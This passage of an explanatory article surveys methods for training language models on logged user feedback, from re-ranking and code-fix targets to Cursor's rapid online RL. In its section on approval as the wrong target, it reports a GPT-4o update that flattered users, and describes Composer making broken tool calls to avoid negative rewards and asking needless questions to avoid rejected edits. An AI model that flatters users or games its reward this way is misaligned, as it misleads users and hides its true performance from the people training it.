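| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Difficult maths and coding prompts (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and some disappear when the conversations are chosen at random. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got worse on difficult maths and coding prompts. When the team instead trained it to imitate the logged responses, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. Imitation had worked well in the eBay study, but here some of the logged responses came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was weaker than the model being trained.

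The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a simulation, a model trained on a user's replies beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. Another language model played the user and judged the results, so it is not yet known how well this works with people.

One objection to the method is that users often mix different kinds of feedback in one message. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into requirements that any correct answer must meet (such as a factual correction), optional refinements (such as a wish for a cooking analogy), and material with nothing to learn from. Only the requirements change the model's default behaviour. A second component learns when an optional refinement would suit a new request. They also add a KL penalty towards the original model. Because this penalty is computed on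 the logged responses, it can't directly restrain what the new model writes after a beginning that isn't in the log.

### Old situations, new responses

Another option is to take only the situation from the log and have the current model respond to it again. *CARE* (2026) does this for customer-service agents. In a failed conversation, everything after the first mistake depends on it, so a better model would never have faced those later turns. The method therefore returns to the decision that went wrong and gives the current model exactly the input that was available then. The model responds, and a copy that is also shown how the conversation ended corrects the response.

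*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a reward based on purchases at the online retailer JD.com. The agent re-ranks the products that the search returned for a logged request. It earns a reward of 1 if the product the customer bought comes first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. A program can therefore score any new ranking, as it could with eBay's search queries. But the log doesn't show whether the customer would have liked another product just as much, so the reward still favours what the old agent sold.

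In a second stage, Zhang, Mao and colleagues sample a new answer and correct it with the help of the customer's reply to the old one. The correction may be out of date if the new answer no longer has the fault the customer complained about.

### Code that users keep

Programmers often fix a bad suggestion themselves, which shows the assistant's developer both that the suggestion was wrong and what the right code was. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used such fixes to train a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. Their system records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion, waits until the programmer has finished working between those two points, and uses the resulting code there as the training target. Another language model cuts this code to the length of a sensible suggestion, with instructions not to change its logic.

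Dong and colleagues report, using the company's own figures, that the share of suggestions users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. They also say that the model improved for users outside the company and that performance kept rising with more data.

When the target is known, training becomes ordinary supervised learning and needs neither propensities nor a reward model. The target still depends partly on the old model, because a mediocre suggestion that a programmer accepts enters the training data as a correct example. The method also depends on users having a reason to correct the output, and someone who gets a poor answer about holiday plans will rarely rewrite it.

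### Replacing the log every few hours

The company Cursor avoids training on old logs by updating its models quickly. Its completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and that Cursor trains it on which suggestions users accept and reject. According to a summary by ZenML, the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data on it.

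The model also learns when to stay silent. ZenML describes the aim as showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold. A reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence would have this effect. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so a suggestion is worth making only if p is above 25%.

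Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor says that a full cycle takes about five hours, including tests to check that the new version isn't worse. This keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy. Even so, the company finds the reward noisy and needs large batches to make progress, and it expects that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported that edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev.

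Frequent updates provide a steady supply of new human judgments on the current model's responses, which standard RLHF lacks. But they require a lot of feedback. Users of a completion tool react to almost every suggestion they see, whereas at Meta's rate of heart reactions, a million messages would yield only about a thousand positive labels.

### When approval is the wrong target

Fresh feedback doesn't help if users reward the wrong thing. The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs up and down from ChatGPT users. It believed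 that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

Refusals cause a related problem, because users dislike them even when they are justified. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases from their data with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Peng and colleagues had a language model check whether a complaint concerned a justified refusal, and corrected 572 labels, only 0.3% of their data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on prompts that called for a refusal, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless prompts that called for an answer. It had apparently learned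 to score nearly all refusals as bad.

A model can also learn to avoid being judged at all. The daily.dev summary describes two such cases in Composer, which made broken tool calls to escape negative rewards and asked unnecessary questions to put off making edits that users might reject. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a higher reward for making no suggestion than for making a bad one, but the same incentive leads an agent to evade the task it is supposed to finish.

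Stricter filtering can also limit what a model learns. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, point out that feedback a model would not have predicted may be either valuable new knowledge or noise, and that the model can't reliably distinguish the two. They give the model a group of similar requests, have it predict what users will want, and compare the prediction with what users asked for. If the two are close, they train the model directly on the feedback. Otherwise, they train a separate critic that suggests revisions to the model's drafts. This reduces the risk from bad feedback, but the model learns most directly from feedback it could nearly have predicted.

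### Does anyone correct for propensities?

No published account appears to describe a language-model assistant that records the propensities of the responses it shows and uses them to reweight users' feedback. Companies may do this without publishing it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They note that an unbiased update from logged responses would require the model that generated them or its token probabilities, and that neither is available for WildChat or the subset drawn from it. They therefore use an unweighted average over the logged responses, which they acknowledge is biased. In preliminary experiments, they estimated the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged responses, but this made no meaningful difference.

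This obstacle applies to public datasets. A company that runs its own model computes the probability of every token as it generates a response, and could store it. The enormous weights of long responses would still be a problem, but much less so for code completion, where suggestions are short. If an update makes each token 2% more probable, a ten-token suggestion has a weight of about 1.2.
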